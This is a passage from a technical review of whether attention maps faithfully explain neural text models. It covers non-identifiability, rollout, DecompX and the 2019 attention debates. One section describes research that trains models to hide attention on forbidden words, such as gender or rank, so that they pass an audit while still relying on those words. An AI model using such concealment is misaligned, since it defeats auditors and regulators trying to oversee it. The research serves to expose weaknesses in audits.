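### Different weights, same output

Suppose three tokens have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Attention weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give the output (0.5, 0.5), as do weights in between, such as (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Someone who saw only the first set of weights would conclude that the head ignored the third token, and someone who saw only the second, that it used no other token. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but it can come arbitrarily close.

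Earlier experiments on recurrent networks had found very different attention weights that left predictions almost unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternatives must exist for long enough sequences. If there are $n$ tokens whose value vectors have $d$ entries, a change to the weights leaves the output the same when it satisfies $d$ equations, and one more equation keeps the sum of the weights at 1. The weights can therefore change in at least $n-d-1$ independent directions. Since softmax weights are all positive, a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

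With three tokens and two entries per value vector, the formula guarantees no free directions. The example works because the third value vector lies exactly halfway between the other two. In BERT-base, where $d$ is 64, the weights are never unique for sequences of more than 65 tokens, and a 512-token input has at least 447 free directions.

Brunner and colleagues' correction, effective attention, removes the part of a row that has no effect on the output by subtracting the row's projection onto all the directions that the value vectors map to zero. In the example, this is the direction (1, 1, −2), and both rows become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. If two tokens have the single-number values 2 and −1 and each gets a weight of 0.5, their effective attention weights are 0.2 and −0.1.

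In BERT, raw and effective attention are identical for sequences of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as sequences get longer. Raw attention peaks on separators in the middle layers, but effective attention does not, which agrees with the norm-based results. Kobayashi and colleagues object that effective attention accounts only for weights that cancel completely, not for how much the values scale the remaining weights. Effective attention also depends on sequence length, so in a 60-token input it would leave a large weight on a tiny vector unchanged.

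*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) narrows the definition of an alternative to weights that the head's query-and-key step can produce. This is a strong restriction, because a row of scores consists of the dot products of one query with all the keys. In BERT-base, the 64 entries of the query determine all 512 scores. If the keys and values stay fixed, another query would have to satisfy 64 equations in 64 unknowns to reproduce the output. Any other solutions are usually isolated, rather than forming the continuous range that the proof allows.

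*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) accepts the proof but objects that effective attention is no longer a probability distribution. It proposes "efficient" attention, a different projection that gives a unique answer and keeps the weights positive and summing to 1. Brunner and colleagues had considered such a constraint but left it for future research, because the constrained weights would again include parts that don't affect the output.

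The three-token example shows why the choice matters. Suppose an analyst sets the third token's value to zero and keeps the weights fixed. The row (0.5, 0.5, 0) still gives (0.5, 0.5), but the row (0, 0, 1) now gives (0, 0). The two heads had the same output before the change and have different outputs after it, so the raw weights contain information that the original output doesn't. Calculating the new output from effective attention would give (0.33, 0.33), which is wrong for both heads.

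Because attention weights are not unique, they can't be inferred from a head's output, and two heads with very different maps can have the same effect on one input. The raw weights are still meaningful, because combined with the values they are a better guide than effective attention to what a head would pass on without a certain token.

### What a deep position still represents

After the first layer, a position's hidden state also contains information that earlier heads moved from other positions. A weight of 0.9 on the position of "insulin" in layer 10 therefore applies to a hidden state that may contain more about the patient's diabetes than about insulin.

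Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT-base on 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens. They used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each hidden state. The median contribution of a token to the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer, so most of the content came from other tokens. The final figure is still about six times what it would be if all tokens contributed equally, and the original token remained the largest single contributor at 70% of positions in the last two layers.

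They also tested whether a token can still be identified from its hidden state. They trained a linear map from hidden states back to the starting vectors, then picked the token in the same input whose starting vector was closest to the result. In the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. A token can therefore be easy to identify from its hidden state even if most of that state's content comes from elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues describe how this could work. Each head reads and writes only a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so one part can preserve the token's identity while others carry information about other tokens.

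In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) reach the harsher conclusion that representations in deeper layers no longer correspond cleanly to tokens, and that relations inferred from attention maps are artefacts. They had hoped to use the maps to study how language models relate a word such as "Labradoodle" to "dog", but the approach failed when they tested its assumptions. By the middle layers, hidden states had become much less similar to the tokens' original vectors. When the team shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, the maps still looked linguistically structured.

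The result on shuffled inputs provides a useful control that anyone who publishes an attention map can run. If a pattern looks just as meaningful after the words are shuffled, its appearance is no evidence that the model related those words. However, the paper gives no figures for either attention result, and whether a map "looks structured" is judged by eye.

The hidden states may still carry information about their tokens despite the drop in similarity. When Brunner and colleagues compared hidden states directly with the starting vectors, they also found fewer and fewer matches after layer 4. But the learned linear map still recovered 93% of the tokens in the last layer, so the information was there in different coordinates.

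Abdelhalim and colleagues' other experiment concerns activations. They trained models to predict properties that people associate with a word, such as what a dog eats, from the word's starting vector. On one set of properties, the predictions scored 0.25 out of a possible 0.27. With shuffled properties, they still scored 0.10 out of a possible 0.13, which shows why such tests need a shuffled baseline. They claim that the shuffled scores were nearly as high as the originals, but this is true only relative to the maximum possible score in each case. On another set, the gap was wide even by that measure (0.30 of 0.59 for the shuffled properties, compared with 0.74 of 0.90 for the originals).

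### Tracing attention back to the input

If a deep position contains content from many tokens, an analyst can try to trace the attention back through the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing this. The simpler one, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer, adds the residual path and multiplies the matrices:

$$\hat A_\ell=0.5\,A_\ell+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\cdots\hat A_2\hat A_1$$

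The identity matrix $I$ represents information that stays at its own position. The row of $R$ for the prediction position gives each input token's share.

Suppose a model has two layers and three positions: A, B and the prediction position P. In layer 1, B's attention weights are 0.8 on A and 0.2 on itself, while A and P attend only to themselves. In layer 2, P's weights are 0.9 on B and 0.1 on itself. Adding the residual path with equal weight changes B's row in layer 1 to 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and P's row in layer 2 to 0.45 for B and 0.55 for P. The only route from P to A goes through B, so A's share is 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18.

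| Token | Layer 2 attention | Product without residual path | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| P | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The last column shows the second method, attention flow, which treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow between P and each token. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, which for A is 0.40. The flow values need not sum to 1.

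The map for layer 2 would give A no role, and both methods correct this. But the result depends heavily on the fixed 0.5. Without the residual path, A is four times as important as B, while rollout ranks A below B. In a real model, the balance between the attention step and the residual path varies. The method in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* measures this balance, but rollout doesn't.

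Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods, rollout and flow, on a six-layer model that predicts whether a sentence needs a singular or plural verb. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69. At least on this task, where one noun usually decides the answer, first-layer raw attention therefore gave most of the improvement over last-layer raw attention without tracing attention across layers.

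On a BERT model that classifies film reviews, the advantage almost disappeared. The scores' correlations with gradients in the last layer were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. Abnar and Zuidema themselves warn that both methods rely on many simplifying assumptions.

*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel et al., 2025) interprets attention matrices as the steps of a random walk, which makes one of these problems easy to calculate. A walker starts at the prediction position in the last layer. In each layer, it stays put with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to a position chosen according to the attention weights. Rollout gives the probability that the walker ends at each input token.

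In a model that masks later tokens, the first position can attend only to itself, so a walker that arrives there never leaves. Vig and Belinkov found that the first token receives 57% of attention on average in GPT-2 small. If every other position gave it that share in each of 12 layers, the walker would move to the first token with probability 0.285 per layer and would have arrived after 12 layers with probability $1-0.715^{12}\approx 0.98$. Rollout would then assign about 98% of the prediction to an attention sink, which may have contributed almost nothing.

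Abnar and Zuidema foresaw that rollout would be biased towards early tokens and advised analysts to correct for the number of positions each token can reach. *AtMan* (2023) reports different problems in a model that answers questions about images and text. Rollout's highlights were concentrated on the last two patches of the image, possibly because of the mask. On a text task, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan, the paper's own method, which changes the attention to each token and measures the effect on the output.

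Rollout also gives the same map for every possible answer. For the 83-year-old heart patient, it would assign age the same share in an explanation of "death" as in one of "survival". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) accepts this limitation and defends rollout as a close readout of how a model routes information to its classification token, which is a weaker claim than one about influence. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) also limits its claims, using words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for what happens to the hidden states.

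### Carrying vectors through the layers

Rollout reduces the information passed between two positions to one number per layer. Suppose A sends B the vector (1, 0), and the head that later moves information from B to P reads only the second entry. None of A's content reaches P, but rollout still assigns A a nonzero contribution to P because it multiplies the attention weights without accounting for the content of the vectors.

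Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep the vectors instead. They split every hidden state into one part for each input token:

$$x_i=\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}$$

Here $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ is the part of the state at position $i$ that comes from input token $k$. They then send each part through the model separately:

1. In the attention step, each part passes through the same value and output matrices as the whole vector, multiplied by the recorded attention weights.
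2. The normalisation step divides every part by the number that the model used for the whole vector.
3. In the feed-forward network, the activation function is the obstacle, because its output for a sum is not the sum of its outputs. The method replaces it with a straight line through zero and the point that the model actually reached.
4. The model's constant terms belong to no token. The method divides each one among the tokens, giving more to parts that are large and aligned with it.
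5. The parts at the classification token pass through the final layers, which turns each into a positive or negative contribution to each possible answer.

The contributions add up to the model's score for that answer. A token can therefore raise the score of one answer and lower the score of another, which neither attention weights nor rollout can show.

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT models for four text tasks by masking the words it ranked highest. On film reviews, average accuracy over all masking levels fell to 40.8%. Accuracy fell only to 57.7% with ALTI, an earlier method that measures vectors within each layer and combines the layers by rollout, and to 64.5% with integrated gradients, a common attribution method. When they kept only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, accuracy fell just 2.6 points from 92.9%.

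Removing the final classification layers from the method hurt its performance most, followed by removing the feed-forward networks, while removing the constant terms had only a slight effect. A simplified version without feed-forward networks or constant terms still outperformed a method based on rollout. This is good evidence that rollout loses information when it reduces vectors to single numbers.

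Contributions can add up exactly and still misstate each token's effect. Take again the neuron that subtracts 1.5 from the number of interacting drugs and so outputs 0.5 only for a patient on both. DecompX would divide the −1.5 equally and credit each drug with 0.25. This hides the interaction, since stopping either drug would remove the whole 0.5.

DecompX also treats the attention weights as fixed, so its attributions leave out a token's influence on where a head attends. A token can change a prediction this way, through the queries and keys, without passing on any content of its own.

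### Many attention patterns for one task

Decomposition follows the whole network because a single component can be uninformative, even in a small model with a fully understood task. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that generate balanced brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". A closing bracket must match the last unclosed bracket, so the model has to identify that bracket. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to it. Wen and colleagues asked whether a successful model needs such a head.

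The main theorem covers two-layer transformers. It assumes that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth (the number of brackets open at that point). It also assumes that the model reaches the lowest possible squared error on strings of every length, and that each bracket's value vector still has an effect after normalisation.

Under these assumptions, the second layer's contributions from a matched pair must cancel. The proof inserts more and more matched pairs into a string. These pairs don't change which bracket should come next, so they must not change the prediction. If each pair left a remainder of (0.1, 0), then 1,000 pairs would add (100, 0) and far outweigh the (0, 1) from an open bracket.

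Cancellation restricts the attention weights very little. An opening bracket and its partner must receive weights in the same ratio whichever closing bracket attends to them. Even attention over all positions meets this condition. Suppose "(" contributes (1, 0), ")" contributes (−1, 0) and "[" contributes (0, 1). After "[()", even attention gives (0, 1/3). After "[()()()", it gives (0, 1/7). Normalisation rescales both to (0, 1), which identifies "[" as the bracket to close. The attention map is flat, and the value vectors contain the information about the brackets.

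The proof that a balanced model can solve the task relies on a six-layer feed-forward network, which is unusually deep, so ordinary models may not work this way. Wen and colleagues therefore trained models with attention fixed to be even, and these reached over 99% accuracy. They also proved an approximate version of the theorem for strings of limited length, in which the effect of a matched pair must shrink as the training strings get longer.

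Another theorem concerns individual weight matrices. Wen and colleagues show that, with high probability, a much larger transformer with random weights can approximate any given smaller transformer once some of its weights are set to zero. Two models that do different things can therefore be identical in any one matrix an analyst chooses to inspect. The theorem does not show that training produces such models.

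In their experiments, Wen and colleagues trained small models, each with two layers of one head, on strings with two types of bracket and a depth of up to four. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend to the last unmatched bracket. To measure how much attention varied between models, the team trained from 40 random initialisations and summed the squared differences between the resulting attention matrices. For one test string, the average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, nearly as large as the 2.85 for purely random matrices.

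When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to pass on only type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. They suggest that the tighter constraint leaves training less freedom. The theorem allows many attention patterns in this setting, but training runs from different starting points reached nearly the same one. Changing the encoding of type and depth, or the learning rate, led to different patterns. An analyst therefore has to check whether a map is stable for each kind of model, and can do so by training the model several times.

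The theory also suggested a better quantity to measure, which is how completely matched pairs of brackets cancel. Models with more complete cancellation did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times longer than those in training. Training the models to ignore added pairs improved their accuracy on these long strings. Cancellation depends on both attention weights and values, so an attention map alone cannot show it.

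These are tiny models of an artificial language, and Wen and colleagues don't claim that interpretable heads never occur. They also say their results are compatible with research that traces whole circuits through a network. But the results do show that a head's function can't, in general, be inferred from its attention map, because a head with a flat map can supply exactly the information the task needs.

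A similar cancellation could occur in a medical model. Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to a code for an infection and 0.4 to a later code for recovery, and the two contributions are opposite vectors of equal length. An attention map would highlight both codes, and norm-based analysis would measure both contributions as large. The contributions sum to zero, but an analyst would discover this only by thinking to add these two vectors before measuring their length.

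## Experiments that test attention weights as explanations

In theory, very different attention weights can produce the same output. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether the weights of trained models still reliably indicate which inputs the models relied on. The early results started a long dispute, partly because the two sides expected different things from an explanation.

Many of these experiments use the same two measures. Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far a prediction has moved. For two sets of predicted probabilities $p$ and $q$, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

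$$\text{TVD}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and that of "negative" rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the TVD is 0.05. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of attention weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are by comparing each with their average $m$:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\frac12\sum_i \alpha_i\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i \beta_i\ln\frac{\beta_i}{m_i}$$

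The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when no token has nonzero weight in both. For the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), it is 0.31.

### Correlations, shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied models that process a text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the BiLSTM's hidden states, and the model computes its answer from that average. The tasks included classifying film reviews as positive or negative, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles.

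They reasoned that if attention explains predictions faithfully, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed, and leave-one-out, which is the TVD after deleting the word. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they agree on half of them. The ranges below cover the two classes in each task.

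| Task | Average tokens | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging model: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on just over two-thirds of pairs. The averaging model in the last column processes each word separately before attention, so each hidden state contains information about only its own word. The averaging model's much higher correlations suggest that the recurrent network causes much of the disagreement by mixing information from different words before attention weighs them.

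Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and ranking these arbitrarily could lower any correlation between measures of importance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that such noise should also weaken the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. That correlation was, on average, more than 0.2 higher than the correlation of either measure with attention. They also concede that attention might agree well with the other measures on the few most important words.

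In a second experiment, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had originally received a large weight. But shuffling changed the output substantially for texts that the model classified as diabetes, perhaps because a few words are almost enough to identify the disease.

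They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals in JSD while changing the prediction by a TVD of at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the model's output stayed at 0.01. The search often found weights close to the maximum JSD of 0.693. Diabetes was again an exception because such weights were hard to find for positive cases.

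These results show that the prediction often did not depend on the particular weights in the heatmap, but the word "waste" may still have been important. A BiLSTM's hidden state at "was" may contain information about "waste", so both sets of weights could give the model access to that information.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether attention correctly ranks the importance of the hidden states it receives, whatever information those states contain. Their models classified questions by topic or reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Some models had one attention layer over the words in each sentence and another over the sentences, while others had a single layer over all the words. The tests covered only the final attention layer.

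In one test, items were removed by setting their attention weight to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But even when the highest weight was larger by 0.4, the two removals often changed the output by nearly the same amount. In the main model, which attends to sentences, 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, kept the same predicted class after either removal.

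A document can contain several sentences that each reveal its topic, so removing any one of them may not change the predicted class. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed, and compared how many removals different rankings required. If the attention ranking requires five removals and another ranking requires two, the attention ranking did not put the decisive items first.

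The main alternative to ranking items by attention weight was to rank them by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each weight, ignoring the weight's size. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder (a step that mixes information between neighbouring or distant items before attention), the gradient ranking required fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The attention ranking still usually required fewer removals than a random order.

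The predicted class often changed only after most items had been removed, and in several comparisons the median share removed was close to 100%. This alone is weak evidence against attention, because a document full of sentences about sport should still be classified as "sport" until few are left. The comparison with gradients is more informative, since the same redundancy affects both rankings.

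These results also depended on the type of encoder. When the encoder let each word draw on only two neighbours on either side, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent network. With no encoder, it changed after even fewer, and attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and should not be used to justify a decision.

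### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection and four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the conclusion drawn from the adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for every text, so they never showed that any model would produce such weights. An average film review has 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result.

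They also argue that attention may provide *an* explanation without being the only one. This defence works if an explanation only has to be plausible. If the explanation has to identify what caused the prediction, they agree that it is a problem when very different weights can give the same prediction.

They first tested whether the model needs attention at all. They trained the BiLSTM with its attention weights fixed at equal values and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with those of the model that learned its weights. Fixing the weights barely changed the score on two news-topic datasets, lowering it from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other, so they dropped both datasets. The score fell more on diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

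To learn how much attention varies without any manipulation, they next trained eight models from different random starting points. The weights were very similar across models on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The weights varied widely on texts without a diabetes diagnosis, so the adversarial weights found for those texts are less remarkable. This variation doesn't prove that any of the attention maps is wrong, since models trained separately may actually rely on different words.

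The third test gives the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model too. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
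| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial model. For each text, its training loss was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversarial model, $b$ is the original, $\hat y$ is the prediction and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. A larger $\lambda$ rewards more unusual attention. Unlike the weights chosen separately for each text, these have to come from one set of parameters that works for all texts.

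On film reviews, one adversarial model had an F1 score of 0.906. Its attention had a JSD of 0.405 from the original's, but its predictions had a TVD of only 0.014. A copy trained only to imitate the original's predictions had a TVD of 0.011, so the unusual attention added almost nothing to the difference in predictions. With a larger $\lambda$, the JSD rose to 0.615 and the F1 score was still 0.905. On diabetes, by contrast, the F1 score had fallen from 0.775 to 0.690 when the JSD reached 0.646.

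Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that the adversarial weights are usually poor guides for the simple model, and take this as evidence that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words. The table supports that conclusion, but the test measures whether the weights mark words that are useful for the task, not whether the original model relied on them. On film reviews, for example, the simple model scored only 0.700 when guided by the adversarial model's weights, although the adversarial model itself scored 0.905. The adversarial model's attention alone would therefore give a poor idea of which words made its accuracy possible.

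### From recurrent models to transformers

None of the models in these three papers was a transformer, and all had only one or two attention layers. Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter worked mainly with recurrent networks, while Serrano and Smith also tested convolutional models and models without an encoder. A transformer has many heads in many layers, and residual connections carry information past each layer. The numbers above are therefore weak evidence of how often a transformer's attention maps are misleading. Serrano and Smith warn that multi-head attention and attention in lower layers may behave differently.

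Brunner and colleagues' measurements on BERT show that the problem of mixed hidden states carries over to transformers. This mixing also fits Abnar and Zuidema's finding that first-layer attention was a better guide than last-layer attention.

The results on shuffled and uniform weights are less certain to carry over to transformers. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite Mohankumar and colleagues, who found that the hidden states of LSTMs are very similar to one another. Any weighted average of nearly identical vectors gives nearly the same result, so shuffling the weights would change little. They also cite Vashishth and colleagues, who found that random weights hardly affect text classification but that uniform weights substantially worsen machine translation. In a transformer, attention is the only step that moves information between positions,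 so the model depends on it more than a BiLSTM does.

Among the medical and social models, life2vec's final pooling step is the closest match to the attention examined in the 2019 tests, which would apply almost unchanged to its weights. Applying them to BERT's 144 heads requires more choices, such as whether to alter one head or all of them and whether to let later layers recompute their attention.

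### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, included BERT in their experiments. They also asked a more practical question, which was whether a developer could pass an audit by training a model to show harmless attention. For each task, they listed forbidden words and added a penalty to the training loss:

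$$R=-\lambda\ln(1-s)$$

Here $s$ is the total attention on forbidden words. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 0.69 if they receive half of the attention and 0.01 if they receive 1%. For BERT, the team either averaged the penalty over heads or, in case an auditor checked each head separately, applied it to the head with the most attention on forbidden words.

They chose tasks in which the forbidden words were known to help. In the first, the model distinguished surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, using data the team had altered to make gender more informative. In the second, pronouns determined the label entirely. For the third, the team added an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and forbade the words of the review. In the last, the model predicted from a reference letter whether a student had been accepted, and the forbidden words gave the student's rank and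 percentile. The table shows BERT's results with $\lambda=0.1$ and the penalty applied to the head that put the most attention on the forbidden words.

| Task | Accuracy without forbidden words | Ordinary model: accuracy | Ordinary model: forbidden attention | Penalised model: accuracy | Penalised model: forbidden attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.1% | under 0.001% |
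| Gender from pronouns | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Film review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.7% | under 0.01% |
| Reference letter | 68.2% | 74.7% | 28.9% | 76.7% | 0.6% |

The penalised models kept their accuracy, which they could not have done without the forbidden words. The second and third tasks provide the best evidence, because accuracy without those words is much lower. On the first task, accuracy is only two points lower, which shows that the model used gender but not how often gender decided a prediction.

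Simpler models used the forbidden words in different ways while giving them little attention. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero in a penalised BiLSTM, it still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time, because the recurrent network had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. A model without a recurrent network could not copy the information. It had instead learned longer vectors for the pronouns to compensate for their small attention weights, so its accuracy fell to about 50% when those weights were set to zero.

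It is less clear how information from the forbidden words reached BERT's prediction. The team prevented forbidden and permitted words from attending to each other, so the classification token had to get the information directly from the forbidden words. Longer value vectors are an unlikely explanation, since they would have to be about 100,000 times longer to offset the fall in attention from 99.7% to under 0.001%. If the penalty left the heads in any layer unconstrained, the classification token could have collected the information there.

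Penalising attention to the words sometimes reduced performance. On film reviews, the penalised BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. In English–German translation with a recurrent model, reducing attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 20.6. That score was still higher than with uniform attention (18.5) or no attention (14.9).

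The accompanying human study used the biographies and three BiLSTMs, which were all about 96% accurate and relied on gender. Three graduate students saw 50 highlighted examples from each model and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. They answered yes for 66% of predictions from the ordinary model and for none from the model trained to hide gender words. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlights captured the model's reasons. Highlights from the ordinary model scored 3.00, and those from the model trained to hide gender words scored 2.67. Highlights from the third model, an adversarial one like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, also did not reveal the influence of gender, but they scored 1.00 because they usually fell on a single uninformative word.

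Three participants are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled. The study also lacked a model that really ignored gender, so it can't show whether people could tell an accurate map from a misleading one. But the participants had no other information about the models, and a larger group probably couldn't have detected the use of gender from maps that never highlighted it.

The experiments show that a regulator can't treat the absence of attention to something as proof that a model ignores it, especially when the developer controls the training. They don't show that ordinary training produces deceptive attention. In the ordinary BiLSTM, gender words received 50.3% of the attention, so its attention map was a useful sign that the model might be using gender.

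### A replication on business processes

The strongest claim in favour of attention comes from *Attention Please* (Käppel, Ackermann and colleagues, 2024), which adapted two of the earlier tests to a transformer that predicts the next activity in a business process. The model has one attention layer with four heads and receives only the names of the activities so far, without times, employees or amounts. The experiments used eight public event logs, although three are filtered versions of a fourth, BPIC12, which records loan applications. The models' average F1 score was 0.74.

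Their first experiment compared ordinary models with models whose attention parameters they had frozen to uniform values. They ran the comparison five times per log and plotted the average JSD between attention weights against the average TVD between predictions. A large JSD with a small TVD would mean that very different attention gives nearly the same predictions. They found no clear case of this. On the full BPIC12 log the JSD was relatively large, but the predictions differed too, so they concluded that the attention can be trusted.

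This conclusion is too strong. Käppel and colleagues list the value and output matrices among the frozen parameters, so changes in the predictions need not come from the attention weights. A small JSD is also ambiguous, because the ordinary model may have learned nearly even attention, which would tell a reader little about which activities matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the accuracy of the two kinds of model, which shows more directly whether learned attention helps.

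The second experiment masked one event at a time, either by replacing it with a padding symbol in the input or by leaving the input intact and setting the event's row and column to zero in every head's attention matrix. The two methods produced almost the same predictions, with small deviations on a helpdesk log. The team inferred that individual attention values are relevant and can serve as an explanation.

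Zeroing an event's column in the attention matrix stops every other position from receiving the event's content, and zeroing its row stops the event's own position from receiving anything through attention. Only the residual connection still carries the event forward. Both operations therefore come close to deleting the event, so their results should agree whether or not the size of a weight reflects importance.

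Suppose a head gives each of ten events a weight of 0.1, but only "application refused" has a value vector that affects the prediction. Masking that event changes the prediction by about the same amount in either version, and masking any of the other nine changes it little. The two versions give similar results for all ten events, even though the equal weights don't show that one event matters more than the rest. The experiment shows that the model uses the attention layer to pass on information about events. To test the weights, the team could have compared each event's weight with the change in the prediction after masking it.

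Käppel and colleagues then built two methods that summarise a model as a graph, with arrows from activities to the ones they make likely. The Backward Explainer makes random changes to a sequence and keeps the versions that leave the prediction nearly unchanged. It then adds up the attention each activity receives and draws arrows from the most attended activities to the likely next ones. The Attention Exploration Explainer also masks activities, combines changes in attention with changes in the prediction, and chooses the arrows only after processing all sequences.

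They evaluated both with several scores. Correctness is the correlation between an activity's importance to the model and its importance to the explainer, which they estimated by masking activities one at a time. Completeness is an F1 score for how well the arrows reproduce the model's predictions.

| Log | Correctness: Backward | Correctness: Exploration | Completeness: Backward | Completeness: Exploration |
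|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC12 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| BPIC12-O | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| BPIC12-W | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| BPIC12-WC | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| BPIC13-CP | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| BPIC13-I | no value | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Sepsis | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Helpdesk | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The correctness scores are better evidence than the masking experiment because they relate the events the explainer uses to the events that change the model's output. But some of the correlation may come from the design of the explainers, which both draw arrows to the activities that the model predicts. An event that changes the prediction will therefore tend to change the explanation too, even if the attention weights are useless. Running the same methods with uniform or shuffled attention would show how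 much the learned weights add, but the paper compares its two explainers only with each other.

The low completeness scores come mainly from missing arrows, and the arrows present are often right. The graphs also change little between very different inputs, averaging 0.14 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means that explanations differ as they should. Käppel and colleagues attribute this to the model predicting the most common paths because its input contains only activity names. Their results support using attention to find some of the dependencies in a small process model, but not treating the weights as a full explanation of the predictions.

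### The case for saliency methods

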